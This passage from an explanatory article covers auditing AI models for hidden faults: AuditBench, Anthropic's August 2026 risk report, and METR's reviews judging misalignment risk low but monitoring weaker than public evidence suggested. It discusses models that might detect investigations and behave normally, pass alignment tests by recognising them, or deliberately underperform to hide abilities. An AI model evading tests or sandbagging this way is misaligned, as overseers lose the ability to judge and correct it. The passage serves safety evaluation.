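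These results are more encouraging for internal analysis than the earlier experiment with X-rays and dog photographs, in which post-hoc explanations were ineffective at detecting artefacts that users didn't suspect, but they don't show that it works better than a thorough investigation of outputs. All the faults were artificial, and a fault that arises by itself over months of training may be easier or harder to find. AuditBench's agent succeeded by asking many questions, which would work less well on a model that detected the investigation and behaved normally throughout.

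### How an outside evaluator weighs the evidence

Developers have to decide whether to use a model long before these disputes are settled. In its August report, Anthropic therefore combines several kinds of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous report rated the risk "very low".

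METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

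Tests are more reliable for showing what a model can do than for showing whether it is aligned. A model that recognises an alignment test can pass by behaving well during it, but recognising a hard test of ability isn't enough to pass, so a success shows that the model has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the model might be deliberately underperforming. To mislead people for long, though, it would have to hide the ability consistently, in ordinary work as well as in tests.

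Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

An argument that relies on a model's limited capability also stops holding as models improve. METR had accepted a similar argument about the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In November 2026, METR had much fuller access to private data when it examined another part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early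 warning threshold for automating AI research.
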